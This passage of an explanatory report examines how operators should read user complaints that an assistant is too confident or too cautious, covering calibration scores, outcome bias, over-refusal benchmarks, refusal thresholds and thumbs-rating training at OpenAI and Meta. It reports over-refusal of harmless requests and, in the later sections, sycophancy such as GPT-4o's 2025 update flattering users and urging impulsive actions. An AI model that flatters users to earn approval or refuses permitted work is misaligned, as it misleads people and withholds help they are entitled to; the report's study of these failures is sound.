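Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in band $m$, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average stated confidence and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right. A score of zero means perfect calibration. Since the formula drops the sign of each gap, the analyst has to look at the bands to see whether the system was overconfident or underconfident.

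The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared distance between the stated probability $q_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. At a stated confidence of 70%, each right answer contributes $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and each wrong one $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so the score for the 100 answers is $(70 \times 0.09 + 30 \times 0.49)/100 = 0.21$.

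Suppose 50 of the 100 questions were routine, and the assistant got 45 of them right. The other 50 were obscure, and it got 25 right. The table compares the two measures on these 100 answers under four ways of stating confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| 80% on every answer, after complaints about caution | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 50% on every answer, after complaints about overconfidence | 0.20 | 0.25 |
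| 90% on routine questions, 50% on obscure ones | 0 | 0.17 |

Each of the operator's corrections makes both scores worse. Splitting the figure by type of question leaves the ECE at zero but improves the Brier score, because it separates out the answers that users need to check. The table also shows that calibration depends on which set of answers is measured. A flat 70% is perfectly calibrated over all 100 answers but 20 points too high on the obscure questions alone.

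### Judging a decision by its outcome

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested for it by telling people everything the decision maker had known, so that the outcome added no relevant information. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose bypass surgery for a man with chest pain, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher on average.

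Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should take the outcome into account, and seven said they should not. Those seven showed the bias anyway, as did all four who believed they had ignored the outcome. A feedback form that tells users to disregard how things turned out may therefore not be enough to prevent the bias.

Another of the experiments, on gambles for money, parallels both complaints about confidence. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, their average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, it was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The students rated his boldness lower when the gamble lost and his caution lower when it would have won, although the odds were the same each time.

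The bias can also outweigh valid evidence. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck whose mix of colors was unknown and then from an ordinary one. Leaving the unknown deck makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, so the classmate who lost had made the better decision. Yet among participants who changed their minds about letting the classmate choose again, 13 of 14 became more willing after a win, and 12 of 15 became less willing after a loss. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people, also found that outcomes affect how people judge decisions.

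Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence. If the judge can't see what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome can suggest that the decision maker knew of a high risk. Over a series of similar decisions, outcomes can also correct beliefs about the odds. Users often can't see what evidence an assistant had, so they can reasonably infer something from an error.

How much a user can infer from one wrong answer depends on the confidence the assistant stated. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that answers stated at 70% are right 70% of the time or only 50% of the time. One wrong answer raises the probability of the worse case from 50% to $0.5/(0.5+0.3) = 62.5\%$, which hardly justifies the label "too confident". But if the assistant had claimed 99%, and the user thought it equally likely that such answers are right 99% or 70% of the time, one error would raise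 the probability of the worse case to $0.30/(0.30+0.01)$, or about 97%, which can justify the label.

### What people can tell before they know the outcome

Asking users before they know the outcome removes outcome bias, but they still need something to judge by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested what people can infer from an answer's explanation alone in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The 301 participants, English speakers in the United States, each estimated the probability that a model's answer was right for 40 questions.

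GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its possible outputs. For multiple choice, this was the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities.

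In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and told the models to write that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of their actual confidence. Afterwards, the researchers kept only the estimates for which wording and confidence matched, to simulate an assistant that hedges when its confidence is low.

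The table gives the ECE, followed by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
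| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

With default explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy. The study found no evidence that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged the answers any better.

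Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that was not statistically significant. The long explanations for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, and the short replies had about nine. A user who judges confidence by the amount of argument may therefore label a short answer too cautious and a long one appropriate when both are equally likely to be right.

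The improvement from matched wording is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good scores on the same data. They also checked other cut-offs, and for GPT-3.5 the average over all of them was an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, using reworded default explanations, gave similar results.

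Matched wording did not help participants choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. They could tell more often that the model might be wrong, but didn't know enough to replace its answer. The questions were also harder than usual for the models, because the researchers had picked them to cover the whole range of confidence. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions shown to participants, compared with 85% of the larger sample those questions came from. In ordinary use, the same trust in its answers would more often be justified.

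These results also complicate the use of labels that people give before the outcome is known. People's estimates followed the wording even though the researchers had assigned it regardless of the model's confidence. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better because they were adopting the model's estimate. Someone who adopts that estimate can't also check whether it was too high.

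### How hedges change trust and use

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses a distinction from human factors research between *trust*, which is an attitude towards a system, and *reliance*, which is what a person does with its advice. A hedge can change either without improving the user's judgement.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions, each with a few steps of reasoning. Some ended with a sentence saying that the model was confident in its reasoning, some with one saying that it was hesitant, and some with neither. Trust in the information averaged 4.14 out of 5 with the confident sentence, 3.97 with neither and 3.75 with the hesitant one. Participants accepted 96%, 91% and 84% of the answers respectively.

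The hesitant sentence appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so it was unrelated to whether the reasoning was right. The experiment therefore shows that people rate answers lower for hesitation, but it does not show that they do so when the hesitation is justified. In written comments, several participants said they valued the AI stating its uncertainty explicitly, and one said this showed how far to trust it. People may want an assistant to admit doubt and still rate its answers lower when it does.

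Whether the lower rating is a mistake depends on what users were asked. If an assistant is rightly unsure, users should trust the answer less and give a lower estimate of its accuracy, but they would be wrong to rate the reply less *appropriate* for admitting the doubt. A measure of trust alone can't show whether users are penalizing honesty or reacting sensibly to it. A direct test would take answers known to be correct 70% of the time, show them to some raters with that figure and to others without it, and ask both groups whether the expressed confidence was appropriate.

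If raters impose such a penalty, training on their preferences would teach models to hedge less. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, mention this as a conjecture from earlier work, along with the alternative that models learn to hedge less from question-and-answer forums. Their experiments concern how models use confident wording and how people respond to it. They asked models multiple-choice questions in five languages, with prompts that made the models add a phrase of certainty or doubt. Of the answers that GPT-4o worded with near-absolute certainty, 15% were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. "Too confident" fairly describes those sets of answers. The Llama models were also right about as often when they hedged as when they claimed to be sure, so their hedges would not have helped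 a user judge which answers were right.

Rathi and colleagues had bilingual people read the opening words of an AI's reply to a hard trivia question and decide whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The same people were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese, whose speakers hedge routinely, than its English translation. An operator who compared "too confident" labels between the two markets would therefore be comparing conventions of speech as well as the assistant's confidence. Rathi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust, so not every hedge lowers it.

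Small differences in phrasing can matter within one language. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. According to a summary by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...".

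Villavicencio and colleagues tested showing uncertainty as numbers and colours. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with prepared replies from a language model, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole reply, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Colouring individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays didn't raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers, and those who saw scores for each step checked the web less. No display reliably improved accuracy. People seem to have used the step-by-step scores partly as a substitute for checking, which is a problem if the scores are wrong.

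### What a valid label needs

A label can be evidence about confidence if the person gives it before knowing the outcome, compares a stated confidence with the evidence available at the time, and lets the operator score it later with many others. In the case of the tenant who wants to sublet a room, a reviewer would read the lease but not the later amendment, and write down the probability that she is allowed to sublet. If the reviewer puts it at 70% and the assistant said 90%, "too confident" is a reasonable label whatever the amendment says. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019), which draws on Baron and Hershey, similarly advises people reviewing cases to consider what was known at the time of a decision before giving feedback on it.

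Reviewers should write down their own probability that an answer is right before seeing the assistant's, since Steyvers and colleagues' participants were so easily led by the model's wording. Once the operator knows which answers were right, it can compute Brier scores for both. If a reviewer of the 100 answers above recognised which questions were obscure and gave 50% for those and 90% for the rest, the reviewer would score 0.17, better than the assistant's 0.21. That would give the operator a reason to act on the reviewer's labels. Expert panels can follow this procedure more easily than users, who usually want to get on with their task.

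The assistant's confidence needs to be a number, because hedging words don't have fixed values. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models don't rank these words consistently across sets of questions, so an answer marked "probably" may be more likely to be right in one subject than in another. Numbers can be unreliable too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality.

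Operators sometimes compute a score from the model's output probabilities and send answers below a threshold to a person. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tried this with eight set-ups of GPT-4o that sorted questions from the UK Parliament by topic. All eight agreed with human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions. Yet a rule that flagged every score below 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of outputs to a reviewer under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Yorke stresses that the score isn't a calibrated probability of being right, and in some set-ups the procedure could read it from a point before the final answer. Users' complaints about confidence under those set-ups would be a poor guide to setting the threshold. The operator would first have to find out how often answers at each score are right.

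Checking whether an assistant's stated confidence is accurate takes a fair number of answers. If its stated confidence of 70% is accurate and its errors are independent, 100 answers given at that confidence will usually include 61 to 79 right ones, so getting 64 right would be no reason to lower the 70%. With 1,000 answers, the usual range narrows to 67% to 73%.

Users' complaints can still help the operator decide which answers to group together. If users call all 30 wrong answers in the example too confident, 25 of the complaints will be about obscure questions and 5 about routine ones. The operator can then draw a random sample of answers to obscure questions, including ones that nobody complained about, and compare the stated 70% with the share that are right.

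## The label "too cautious" and refused requests

A user who calls a system too cautious may have received a hedged answer or no answer. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request. If a programmer asks how to kill a process on a server and gets a warning about violence, anyone who reads the exchange can see that an answer would have hurt nobody, so the programmer's complaint is good evidence of a fault.

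Other complaints are harder to interpret. Suppose a man asks an assistant for the home address of a woman he names, and says he wants to send her flowers. He knows whether that is true, but the assistant doesn't, and it has to respond the same way to everyone who sends that message. If 990 out of 1,000 people who send it are honest, those 990 can truthfully say that the refusal was needless in their case. Refusing may still be the right rule because of the other ten. As with the tenant's lease, the response should be judged by the evidence the system had, which doesn't include the man's real intentions.

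He also bears little of the harm that the refusal was meant to prevent. He loses a few minutes, whereas an answer could put the woman in danger. She isn't a user and took no part in the conversation, so she can't rate it, and persuading more users to respond wouldn't add her view. Feedback on such refusals therefore comes only from the people they inconvenience.

Some refusals protect a third party, some protect the user, who may be a child, and some occur only because the system lacks the necessary data. Users' complaints are more informative about refusals for lack of data, since no one else has a stake in them.

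### How refusals fare in Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how refusals affect votes on Chatbot Arena, using 49,938 pairs of answers, each to a single prompt with no follow-up. Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then hand-labelled 3,500 answers from pairs in which at least one answer contained such a phrase.

In an *ethical refusal*, the system declines because of harm, law or morality. In a *technical refusal*, it declines because of its own limits, such as being unable to look up today's gold price. Pasch counted answers that gave both reasons as ethical refusals, and answers that raised a concern but attempted the task anyway as disclaimers. Pasch then trained a small language model on these hand labels to classify the rest of the answers. It matched 88% of the hand labels in a test set. Refusals and disclaimers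 made up 59% of the hand-labelled answers but only 13% of the full data, so the model's accuracy on the full data may differ.

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ordinary answers 36%. Ethical refusals won 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers, and technical refusals won 13%. These figures don't show how many refusals were mistaken, because a justified refusal can also lose a vote. But voters were more lenient toward refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

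When people are asked whether a response was ethically appropriate, their answers may still reflect their dislike of refusals. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in these judgements, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. People reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

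People can also prefer a made-up answer to an honest refusal. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with made-up ones and least with refusals. Adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, still below satisfaction with made-up answers. An operator who treated low satisfaction as a sign of too much caution could end up replacing refusals with made-up answers.

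Models often refuse without explaining why. Of the refusals that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analysed, 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason and 1% cited a lack of ability. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Some users who label a refusal "too cautious" may therefore be objecting to the lack of explanation, and the operator could address that complaint by explaining the refusal while still withholding the answer.

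### Model judges and users disagree

Operators increasingly use a language model in place of human raters. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B the same pairs of answers that users had judged, and asked each model to pick the better answer or declare a tie. Both models chose a tie far less often than users did. This raises win rates for almost every kind of answer, so the ratio of wins to losses is a fairer comparison.

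| Wins per loss | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Technical refusals | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Ethical refusals | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama, rated ordinary answers and technical refusals much as users did, but they rated ethical refusals much more favourably. The difference remained after Pasch controlled for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of answer it was compared with. An ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o did and 23 when Llama did. Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, whereas both models penalised them less.

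Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suspects that it comes from the judges' own safety training, though Pasch did not observe that training. Pasch declines to say whether users or models are right, and notes that refusals can be essential where a system serves minors or has legal duties. A model judge might give weight to people outside the conversation, or it might just recognise the wording that its developers rewarded, so its verdicts can't show whether users' complaints about refusals are justified.

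### Tests with labels from researchers

Researchers can avoid relying on either by deciding in advance which requests a system should answer. XSTest, an early test of this kind that Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe requests that look sensitive and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A system that refuses everything would pass on the unsafe requests and fail on the safe ones. The test also distinguishes full refusals from partial ones. Röttger and colleagues found that instructing a model to be safe could increase both justified refusals and over-refusals.

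Later tests grew larger by using models to write or check the labels. *OR-Bench* (2024) used language models to decide which prompts were harmful, but a manual check showed that keywords could mislead them. For example, they could label as toxic a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal, because it contained the word "illegal", which is the same mistake an over-refusal test is supposed to detect. To correct this, *OR-Bench* had a model without a moderation mechanism answer the question, and used the answer to judge whether the prompt was harmful.

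The older tests now reveal little about leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as close to saturated for the models it examined, meaning that scores have little room to improve. Its own screening used 7,664 harmless, controversial and harmful prompts, so the results are overall refusal rates rather than over-refusal rates.

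Refusal rates depended heavily on the counting method. Searching for phrases that typically open a refusal gave 32.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. When two other models read the responses, the rates were 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 tended to refuse in a conversational way that the search missed.

Even the second comparison omits requests that a separate classifier blocked before they reached Opus 5. The classifier blocked 794 prompts, 517 of them from sets that other researchers had labelled harmless, and the model refused 790 of the rest. Blocks and refusals together make up 20.7% of all prompts, almost the same as the rate for GPT-5 mini, which had no such blocks. A user sees no answer in either case and may not know whether the classifier or the model stopped the request. The operator has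 to check which one did before acting on a "too cautious" label, because retraining the model won't fix the classifier.

### Telling requests apart and refusing more readily

A system may over-refuse less because it has become better at recognising harmless requests, or because it has become more likely to answer any request, including harmful ones. *Signal detection theory*, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two changes.

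In this theory, the system estimates how harmful each request is and refuses when the estimate passes a threshold. Harmful requests usually get higher estimates than harmless ones, but the two sets of estimates overlap. The system's *discriminability* is how far apart the two sets are. Its *response bias*, or criterion, is where the threshold is set.

Both can be calculated from two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. In the standard version of the theory, impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and

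$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)].$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. A higher $d'$ means that the system is better at telling the groups apart, and zero means that it can't. The system leans towards refusing when $c$ is negative and towards answering when $c$ is positive.

Suppose a system receives 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests. The table compares it with two possible updates.

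| | $d'$ | $c$ | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2 | 0 | 84 | 143 | 16 |
| More lenient update | 2 | 0.5 | 69 | 60 | 31 |
| More discriminating update | 3 | 0 | 93 | 60 | 7 |

If everyone whose harmless request is refused labels the refusal "too cautious", and nobody else does, both updates cut complaints from 143 to 60. The lenient update nearly doubles the number of harmful requests answered, while the discriminating one more than halves it. If people with harmful requests also complain about refusals, complaints total 227 for the original system, 129 for the lenient update and 153 for the discriminating one. The operator would then prefer the lenient update, although it answers more than four times as many harmful requests as the discriminating one.

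Having experts review every refusal would help, but not enough. After the discriminating update, they would find 93 harmful and 60 harmless requests among the refusals. They would find the same numbers if 135 of the 1,000 requests had been harmful and the system had refused 69% of those and 7% of the rest. In that case $d'$ would be about 2, no better than before the update. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to know how many harmful requests the system answered.

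Users are unlikely to report harmful answers. Someone who wanted harmful help and got it has no reason to complain, and the person it may hurt doesn't know about the conversation. The operator therefore needs labels on a random sample of released answers too. The sample has to be fairly large because harmful answers are rare. On average, 100 released answers would include between three and four harmful ones under the lenient update and fewer than one under the discriminating update.

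The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as how often it occurs. Moving from the original system to the lenient update spares 83 people a needless refusal but allows 15 more harmful answers. The change is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is less than about 5.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may be true for a request about mild profanity, but it probably isn't for a request for a stranger's address. Users can say how bad a refusal was for them, but harmful answers can also hurt people who aren't asked for feedback.

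### Thirteen models under different instructions

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method to 13 models. They kept the requests the same and varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Their 72 prompts fell into eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Some prompts contained only the priority, others added when it applied, and others also included instructions for uncertain cases.

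Ten models with publicly available weights answered XSTest's 450 requests and 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each for this analysis.

Discriminability ($d'$) ranged from 0.98 to 4.08 across the models. The system prompts mainly changed the threshold ($c$), which averaged 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusal. It was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, that drop from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

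More detailed instructions also made models refuse more readily, with $c$ falling from 0.51 for the vaguest prompts to 0.36 for the most detailed. The difference in discriminability was small (2.36 versus 2.41) and not statistically significant. The choice of prompt family affected discriminability somewhat, but less consistently than it affected the threshold.

An operator who responds to complaints about caution by rewriting the system prompt should therefore expect the model to also answer more harmful requests. Switching to a model with a higher $d'$ could reduce both errors. But the study's figures don't reliably rank the leading models, because $d'$ depends on how difficult the requests are, and some models answered only a few.

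The study's labels are a weaker point. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled each response without seeing the request. It chose from six categories, including compliance, refusal and "safe help", which means declining or limiting the unsafe part of a request while offering a safe alternative. The labels were fairly consistent across three versions of the model's instructions, but Gupta and Tanwisuth note that the versions could share the same mistakes.

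One person checked 105 responses, all from the three commercial models, and agreed with the automated judge's labels on 72 of them (kappa 0.56). The judge agreed on 18 of the 21 responses that the person called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the person called safe help. It labelled 15 of the other 22 as compliance, 6 as refusals and 1 as a request for clarification. Labelling safe help as compliance doesn't affect $d'$ or $c$, since the calculation treats both as non-refusals. Labelling it as a refusal does affect them, and the 6 such cases mean that the person agreed with at most three in four of the judge's refusal labels.

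An AI-assisted review of the disagreements later suggested that the person had also applied the categories inconsistently. The check does not cover the ten other models, which supplied most of the data. The finding about thresholds is better supported than any figure for safe help, because it held for every model and in a repeat analysis using the same 28 requests for all of them. But operators would often want safe help instead of a blunt refusal, and this labelling method can't reliably measure how often it happens.

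### Meta's false refusals on two kinds of traffic

The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on which harmless requests people send. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tracked *false refusals*, where the model wrongly declined to give a normal answer. On internal conversations, the rate peaked above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and was about 20% by the last. On users' conversations, it fell from over 20% to under 5%.

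The internal conversations came from data vendors, user-experience researchers and content specialists, who talked to the model to give feedback on particular aspects of it. They may have probed sensitive subjects more often than ordinary users did. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 40% of harmless requests that look sensitive and 2% of other harmless requests. Its false-refusal rate is 21% if half of the harmless requests look sensitive, and about 4% if one in twenty does. So a difference in the mix of requests could produce a gap as large as Meta's, even with the same model.

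Differences in measurement may also have contributed. Nie and colleagues say that a language model judged false refusals on both sets of conversations, but elsewhere they describe the metrics on user traffic as rule-based. They also filtered users' conversations for safety and privacy before sampling, which may have removed some of the requests the model was most likely to refuse by mistake.

Users may also change what they ask in response to refusals. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to model how users choose between assistants and between safe and risky prompts when an assistant might refuse. If people stop sending requests they expect a system to refuse, or take them to a competitor, complaints about caution will fall although the system is as strict as before. To check whether a new version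 refuses fewer harmless requests, the operator can give both versions the same requests and report the results separately for those that look sensitive and those that don't.

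## Thumbs ratings as a training signal at OpenAI and Meta

Wen and colleagues trained models in a laboratory on signals that imitated people's approval. OpenAI and Meta have trained widely used products with the help of *thumbs data*, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users volunteer on a chatbot's answers. Both companies have published accounts of the problems they ran into.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

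OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals. OpenAI chooses these signals by considering, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written principles for its models, and whether users like the answers. The weight it gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

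The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs data from ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, which compare a new version, given to a small number of users, with the old one. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of this hands-on testing, and none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' apparent approval rather than the testers' impressions.

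The A/B tests were a weak check on this update. OpenAI says such tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained on thumbs data should do well on thumbs ratings whether or not its answers have improved, so the tests partly measured the same signal used in training.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about a day.

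In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes, not to thumbs data alone. Each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed when combined with the others. Together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

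Later research makes it plausible that memory contributed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. This made all 14 models tested wrongly agree with the user more often, by an average of 7 percentage points. The profiles were synthetic and sat directly before the message, so the effect in a real product could be smaller.

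OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update. These commitments do not include removing thumbs data from the reward signals, and OpenAI described that signal as "often useful".

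### What Meta's models learned from thumbs

Meta's AI characters are meant for entertainment and social contact. Nie and colleagues therefore judged each version by how much people used it in seven-day A/B tests, rather than by whether its answers were right. *Engagement breadth* measures how regularly users engage with the product, and *engagement depth* measures how much they engage, among those who engage at all.

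The main reward came from a model that predicted which of two replies trained annotators would prefer. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a "love" emoji, write a comment, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The training target was 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it didn't, so in the thumbs-up model, a satisfied user who gave no rating counted the same as a user who disliked the reply.

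In a small study, predictions of thumbs-ups and of continued conversation correlated closely with the annotators' preference model. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made models that predict these user responses unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

One problem was delayed feedback. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then reacted to the concrete answer at the end, so the model learned to favour wordy answers over questions. For the tenant who wants to sublet a room, the best first reply might be to ask whether she has signed any amendments. If she rates only the final answer, the question that made it accurate will count as a reply with no thumbs-up.

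Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, where people and characters exchange pleasantries such as "have a good night". A model trained on these ratings may learn that friendly phrases earn approval. Nie and colleagues connect this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

The ratio of positive to negative labels varied between uses of the product, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply. The reward models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. Someone who is already enjoying a conversation may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply, so the rating overstates the reply's quality.

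Users choose which replies in a conversation to rate. They delay rating, and their ratings cluster at the end of the conversation, so the data would be biased even if every thumbs-up were accurate.

### The failure of version 12

Meta's clearest setback was the twelfth version. To check a new version before release, Nie and colleagues measured its *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a reward model ranked its reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. When users tried it, engagement breadth barely changed (up 0.05%) and engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

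Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited set of conversations, and its scores become unreliable for replies unlike those in that set. Training too aggressively for high scores moves the chatbot towards such replies. The researchers don't single out thumbs data as the cause, but they cite the failure, along with the four biases, as a reason not to use predictions of users' reactions directly in reinforcement learning.

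Meta's researchers now track both win rates and treat a large gap between them, or an unusually high value of either, as a warning. They aim for about 60% and a maximum of 65%, although elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%. Engagement rose again with versions 13 to 15, and version 14 increased breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The evidence for the exact limit is thin because it comes from one clear failure among eight versions released after the public launch, and Meta also changed other things between versions. For example, version 12 used many more emojis than most, and the researchers revised the annotators' guidelines to reduce them.

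To choose training examples, Meta still uses predictions of whether users will give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Its system generates several replies to a user's message, ranks them using these predictions and the reward model, and trains on the best one if it scores highly enough.

### Why optimisation enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes an unwanted behaviour more common. They treat training as a search for high reward that also penalises moving far from the original model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $y$ to a certain prompt, and $r(y)$ the reward for that reply. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly training pursues the reward. The ideal result of training is then

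$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the original model's replies and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply becomes more or less likely according to its reward.

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, so

$$\pi_\beta(y) \approx \pi_0(y)\,\bigl[1 + \beta\,(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_0[r])\bigr].$$

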